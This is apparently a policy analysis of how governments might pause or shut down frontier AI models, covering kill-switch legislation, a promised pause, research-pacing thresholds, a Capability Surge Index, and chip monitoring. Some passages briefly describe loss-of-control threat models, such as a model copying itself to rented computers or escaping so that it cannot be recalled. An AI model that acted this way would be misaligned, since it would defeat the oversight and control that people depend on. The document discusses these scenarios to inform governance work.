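Critics worry about what else officials might do with such powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many state emergency laws were meant for floods, fires and enemy attacks. These laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. A governor who declared an AI emergency might gain all these powers.

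Cato cites state emergency powers during Covid-19. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed emergency declarations to continue indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck down the law. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, but only in 2021, after the governor had used the power. Cato therefore wants limits in place before anyone is tempted to abuse an AI emergency. A declaration would need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. It would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and any renewal would need new evidence and another vote. The law would also list which powers a governor could use.

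Cato argues that a governor could still act in the first hours of an emergency under these conditions, because the vote comes afterwards. That is convincing about the vote and the expiry date, and both would improve the Kill Switch Act, which requires only a report to Congress. It is less convincing about the independent findings. Cato thinks a company's internal warning should not be enough on its own, but the company will often be the first to see the danger, and independent findings could take weeks if no outside body already has access to the model. Requiring them is reasonable only alongside something like California's permanent auditors.

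Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The two federal bills and California's report do name who would decide, but they are vaguer about when, using phrases such as "loss-of-control scenario" and "imminent catastrophic risk". A precise threshold would make abuse harder but could miss a danger nobody had described in advance.

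Rozenshtein's account of the June order gives supporters of a new law their best reply to opponents. The government already had the power to switch off frontier models, and it used that power without published standards against a company with which it was in conflict. Rejecting the new bills would not remove that power. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Only days before the letter came, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

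But the Kill Switch Act would not repeal the export controls, so officials who found the Act's conditions inconvenient could still send another letter. To reduce arbitrary power, Congress would also have to say that the new procedure was the only way to order a shutdown, or at least the usual one.

Thierer expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety, which would leave a "false baseline of safety". The record of voluntary safeguards gives some reason to doubt that competition would do better. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about an attack that lasts a few hours, but the power would be more useful for keeping a model off while investigators worked out what had happened.

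### The argument about China

The Trump administration's main reason for restraint is that China will take the lead if American companies slow down. Sanger and Volz report that on 10 September Trump said he worried that the country would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win. An American shutdown order does not bind a Chinese developer, and no one can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If dangerous capabilities are coming anyway, it may well be better for the United States to have them first and use them for defence. CEPA's account of the June ban suggests that even a few weeks can help competitors.

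The strength of this argument depends on the kind of order. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If the government stopped all of them for one month while Chinese companies carried on, the lead would fall to seven months, and an eight-month halt would eliminate it. An order against a single company after an incident would set the country back much less, because its American rivals could continue. The argument is therefore strong against a general halt with no end date, and is a good reason to put an expiry date in the Kill Switch Act, but it is weak against brief and narrow orders.

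Trump also said that the United States was leading China "by a pretty good period". If he is right, the country can delay somewhat for safety without losing its lead. Being ahead also would not protect it from losing control of its own models.

The administration has sometimes let other concerns outweigh China's progress. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped. In June the administration turned off two of America's most capable models. It evidently accepts that security can justify losing ground to China, but wants to decide when, rather than follow a rule set in advance.

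## Proposals for timely government action on AI

The American bills would let officials stop a dangerous AI model and decide when to do so. Researchers have proposed other ways to divide the decision between rules set in advance and later judgement. These range from a promise to halt AI development at a threshold to preparation without any threshold.

| Design | Indicator | Who decides | What follows | If the forecast is wrong |
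|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promised pause | Benchmarks, investment and economic data | A panel of experts | A one-month halt and an international convention | The country loses a month's progress, or halts too late |
| Thresholds for automated research | How dangerous the automation of AI research has become | Left open in the authors' summary | Companies move resources to safer work | The work they do instead still has some value |
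| Guided discretion | The Capability Surge Index | A government coordinator | Tighter or looser controls on companies' internal models | The coordinator changes the controls again |
| Preparation without a trigger | None | Leaders at the time | Whatever they choose | Governments waste money, or leaders act late |

### A promised one-month pause

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month when an "intelligence explosion" begins, meaning a period in which AI speeds up technological progress about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The proposal is a sketch, and its author does not currently plan to develop it further.

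A panel of leading experts would decide whether the explosion had begun, using benchmarks of AI capability, investment figures and economic data as guidelines. If it decided so, the pause would follow without a new decision by the president. Because the trigger still depends on judgement, this moves the discretion from politicians to experts, who do not have to win elections but would probably come under heavy pressure from companies.

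The threshold for the pause has to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking control and before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest. It also has to come late enough for politicians to take it seriously and for AI to help with the negotiations. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

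A month is very short for that agenda, but Forethought expects governments to do much of the work beforehand, once they know a convention is coming, as often happens when a new country writes its constitution. It also argues that declaring a threshold would turn gradual acceleration into a definite event, which politicians and the public find easier to respond to.

If the panel acts too early, the direct loss is small. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a one-month pause leaves it about 16% shorter than it would otherwise be. The loss of credibility could be greater, because a government that had paused for nothing would find a second pause harder to defend. One reader of the proposal also worries that governments might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build gradually.

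Acting too late could be much worse. Suppose it takes two months for the panel to decide and the delegates to meet. If capabilities still double every four months, they grow 1.4-fold in that time, but if automated research has cut the doubling time to two weeks, they grow about 20-fold. Forethought accepts that the plan works best if the acceleration takes months or a few years. It suggests settling the agreements in advance so that the pause can start as soon as the threshold is crossed, but the panel would still need time to decide.

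The United States would also have to keep its promise when racing ahead looked most rewarding, the problem that undid Anthropic's promise to pause. Forethought argues that pausing would make rivals less likely to steal models or attack first, and that leaders would be uneasy about what was coming. It also suggests that AI researchers form a union whose members refuse to work past the threshold unless the government keeps its word, which would give the promise some force. But the union would need to strike at roughly the time when AI could do its members' research, and a strike would then have much less power.

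### Pacing automated research

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

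The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up progress until no one can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no threshold. This allowed people with very different forecasts to sign, an advantage Karnofsky had also seen in if-then commitments.

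thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. By a rough count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. The letter therefore shows that many senior people are worried, but it is weak evidence of what most employees think.

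The signatories appealed to government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, too, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the letter too mild. In his view, its references to security measures and oversight suggest that ordinary methods could contain a self-improving system, which he doubts. He said that if engineers disagreed in the same way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

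*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests one way to pace AI development. It proposes first specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

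Moving research resources to safety slows progress without halting it. Suppose a company's models double in capability every four months, and it moves 30% of its research resources to safety. If progress slows in proportion, the doubling time rises to about 5.7 months, and growth that would have taken a year takes 17 months. The company gains five months and does more safety research. If the alarm was false, that research still has some value, although customers have waited longer for better models.

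The think tank's researchers are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. They therefore recommend only preparations that meet five criteria:

- they target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- they slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- they cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
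- they do not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- they do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations in areas such as transparency, government expertise, technology for verifying agreements, and diplomacy. They want these preparations partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

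Their plan depends heavily on knowing how far companies have automated their research. They want companies to publish this, but they oppose a law requiring it, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to subjects such as risk management and incidents. A company approaching a threshold would have a reason to publish less. Unless officials obtained the figures another way, they could fail to notice when it crossed the threshold.

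### The Capability Surge Index

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies guided discretion to AI by adapting the countercyclical buffer for banks. An AI company's buffer would consist of safety work and restrictions, such as testing models more independently, limiting more tightly what they can access, and expanding their use more slowly. The system would cover models that companies use internally, which existing rules mostly do not.

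The central measure is *Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR), an estimate of how much damage a model m could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend:

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m).

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach compared with the most widely deployed model, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

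Mehta illustrates the formula with a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. With an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, it scores 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the agent's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these higher values, which raise the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ in this example, so withholding information can put a company under stricter rules.

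The *Capability Surge Index* tracks the whole industry. Mehta defines it as the recent rate of change in total ECAR across the most important laboratories, supplemented by two faster inputs: whether models have crossed pre-declared thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Mehta gives no equation for combining the three inputs, no weights, and no level at which the index would signal danger.

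The table works out the main input for three invented laboratories, with computing power and ECAR in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Laboratory | C × A × R, first quarter | ECAR | C × A × R, second quarter | ECAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.40 | 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.80 |
| East | 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.30 | 3 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.42 |
| West | 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 |
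| Total | | 0.80 | | 1.40 |

Total ECAR rises by 75% in a quarter, although the computing power behind these models rises by only 11%. Most of the increase in ECAR comes from autonomy, which a threshold based on computing power, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would miss.

The formula can also show a decline during a surge in AI capability. In this example, suppose a smaller laboratory outside the index builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous record holder. That system becomes the new 1, so the other models' autonomy scores halve. The second-quarter total falls to 0.70, and the index drops by 12.5%. The two faster inputs might still trigger the alarm, but a simpler remedy would be to measure both quarters against the same system.

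A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could set the buffers at its discretion. If the index rose 75%, the coordinator could double the required independent testing or explain why the rise was harmless. Mehta would also allow immediate tighter controls on a model that crosses a declared danger threshold. The coordinator would relax the buffers in calmer periods, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

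A false alarm does fairly little harm, because the coordinator can call off extra testing or lift a delay on a launch. A missed alarm is more serious than in banking, since no equivalent of a central bank can step in afterwards if a dangerous system spreads. Mehta also concedes that the metrics could create false assurance, because they are estimates built on other estimates. As long as it gave reasons, an AI coordinator could also disregard the index, as European authorities have largely done with the banking indicator.

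### Preparation without a trigger

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments postpone most substantive rules on AI but start building the ability to make them. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology this powerful will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

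Under these proposals, governments would collect reports from companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and share information with allies. Winter and Bullock want measures that cost companies very little. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would accept almost unlimited government spending, because they think even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify it. If AI progress stalls, most of that spending will have been unnecessary.

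They list if-then rules as one flexible form regulation could take, and they want agencies to be able to update legal definitions without waiting for the legislature. But they do not say what should cause a government to stop preparing and start regulating.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make the vague instruction to "build capacity" specific. Planners start with imagined crises instead of forecasts and work out what a government would need to respond. If a model copied itself to rented computers today, for example, a government would need someone to detect it, an agency to take charge and the legal power to have it shut down.

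The researchers consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This method produces a wide range of scenarios and makes the planners' choices visible. It is meant to avoid repeating a mistake in American emergency planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios were about terrorism.

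They then list 65 things that a government might need to do, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". For each scenario, a rater answers three questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can then apply its own priorities to the ratings. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm, while another might count only those in which it changes the course of the crisis.

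In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that all but one generally needed advance preparation. In 62% of the cases rated for loss-of-control scenarios, governments needed a capability that they could not improvise, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

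Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked high under nearly every set of priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive measures, under which containing a deployed model came first. If these rankings hold, a government could start on mobilisation and joint action before settling its attitude to risk.

These findings are very tentative. Mengesha and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, and no capability had more than two raters. They acknowledge that their method shows which abilities a government needs but not when to invest in them. They avoid triggers partly because disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers made the opposite complaint about Winter and Bullock's strategy, that it "assumes you'll know when to exercise the option".

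### If the last chance is invisible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI when they decide to. He considers an international ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power, with most AI chips in monitored data centres. He identifies 15 developments that would make such a ban harder and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse.

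Progress in training methods reduces the computing power needed for a given capability, with estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. If training a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today, then in two years it would take about 11,000 at the low estimate and fewer than 30 at the high one. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips, but 30 could be hidden in a small room.

Restraint is much easier before a dangerous model exists than afterwards. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Developers also make many copies during training, and no government can reliably prove to another that it has deleted them all.

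Barnett argues that nobody knows which chip sale or training run will make restraint impossible, and that governments may find out only afterward. He therefore wants them to act early through measures that would not halt AI development: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor how chips are used, requiring reports from companies and negotiating with China.

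His argument applies most strongly to the promised pause. The experts would have to recognise a moment that may be visible only in hindsight, and a company might train a dangerous model before the experts saw the benchmarks. Nobody could verify that other countries had paused unless the tools to do so had already been built. Forethought's plan therefore needs something like Barnett's preparations to work.

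The Institute for Progress's thresholds could fail in the same way, though its plan includes work on verification and diplomacy. The institute also wants existing AI to spread faster, which may make later restraint more difficult, as Barnett expects governments to find AI harder to restrain once society depends on it. This problem is limited, because the ban he considers would still let people use existing models that are not dangerous.

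The problem with Mehta's index is that it multiplies by reach, so a very capable but completely isolated model has an ECAR close to zero. Mehta proposes a small minimum reach for such models, but according to Barnett, the danger rises sharply as soon as the model exists, because someone may copy or steal it.

Preparation without a trigger is more timely because it starts now. Winter and Bullock warn that the best time for a proportionate response may have passed before the risks are unmistakable. But expert staff and good information do not preserve the ability to restrain AI if the chips have already spread. The same gap appears in the pilot, where the capabilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios were all ways to contain computing power, models, their deployment or infrastructure.

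Barnett's argument also has a weakness: people could have cited an invisible deadline as a reason to act early in 2020, and could do so again in 2035, whatever the evidence. The argument is more useful with even a rough probability. If each year of waiting carries a 5% chance of losing the ability to restrain AI, the chance of losing it within five years is about 23%. That would justify considerable spending on chip tracking, which takes years to build, but would not by itself justify stopping AI development today.

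### If early rules are wrong or misused

Past cases support Winter and Bullock's warning that early rules can miss their target. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the strongest systems of the time. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier research, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the threshold would clearly have become outdated.

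The four designs depend to different degrees on a correct forecast. A threshold for automated research is based on the assumption that automation is the main danger, and would do little about a biological attack that uses an ordinary model. Forethought's panel can interpret its benchmarks, and Forethought's convention can take up subjects nobody expected. Mehta would revise the reporting rules at least once a year. The planning method depends least on a correct forecast, though its scenarios are still limited to what its designers imagined.

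A rule can target the right risk and still give power to people who misuse it. Mehta warns that a coordinator could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand back doors or punish companies that are out of political favour. A later government with worse motives could inherit even a voluntary system. Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review, and an expiry date unless the legislature renews the system.

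In the American version, Mehta suggests that companies report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. That department issued an unpublished order against Anthropic in June, so companies would have reason to ask for the legal limits before handing over their reports.

Barnett's measures carry a similar risk. If every AI chip had to report its location to work, as he suggests for future chips, a government could watch a political opponent's data centre as easily as a dangerous training run. He also recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and giving them access through large cloud companies instead. That would make monitoring easier but leave smaller companies dependent on a few powerful firms.

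Governments could legally repeal such a system but might not manage to in practice, since Winter and Bullock note that regulation tends to persist once adopted. Both acting and failing to act therefore risk irreversible error. A month's pause and extra testing are easy to end, but a permanent monitoring system is harder to remove, and a dangerous model that has escaped may be impossible to recall.

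### Evidence about AI and trust in government

Several of these disagreements are about facts, such as how fast automated research will accelerate progress, whether tests will reveal the acceleration in time, how many chips a dangerous model will need, and whether the United States is more than a month ahead of its rivals. Forethought's plan makes sense if the acceleration takes months, but the delegates would arrive too late if it took days, and ordinary legislation would probably be fast enough if it took decades. AI companies already hold much of the relevant evidence, so better reporting would narrow these disputes even if nobody adopted a trigger.

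Evidence about AI cannot show whether officials will use their powers fairly. A person who accepts everything Barnett writes about chips may still oppose tracking them because of what a future president could do with the system. Each design requires a different kind of trust. Under the promised pause, other countries must trust the United States to stop when it is winning and to listen to their delegates. Guided discretion relies on a coordinator to act on a worrying index even when the president would rather not. If governments only prepare, the public must trust future leaders to use those preparations.

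Winter and Bullock also differ in values from supporters of strict precaution, and neither better tests nor better laws would remove that difference. Winter and Bullock start by observing that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, but they admit that nobody can yet determine scientifically whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks. Supporters of strict precaution want developers to prove that their systems are safe first.

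Verification can sometimes take the place of trust. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but in the START treaties they agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites. Barnett hopes that chip monitoring could serve a similar purpose for the United States and China. The monitoring would have to start before either country trained a dangerous model, because inspectors cannot yet count copies of a model the way they count missiles.
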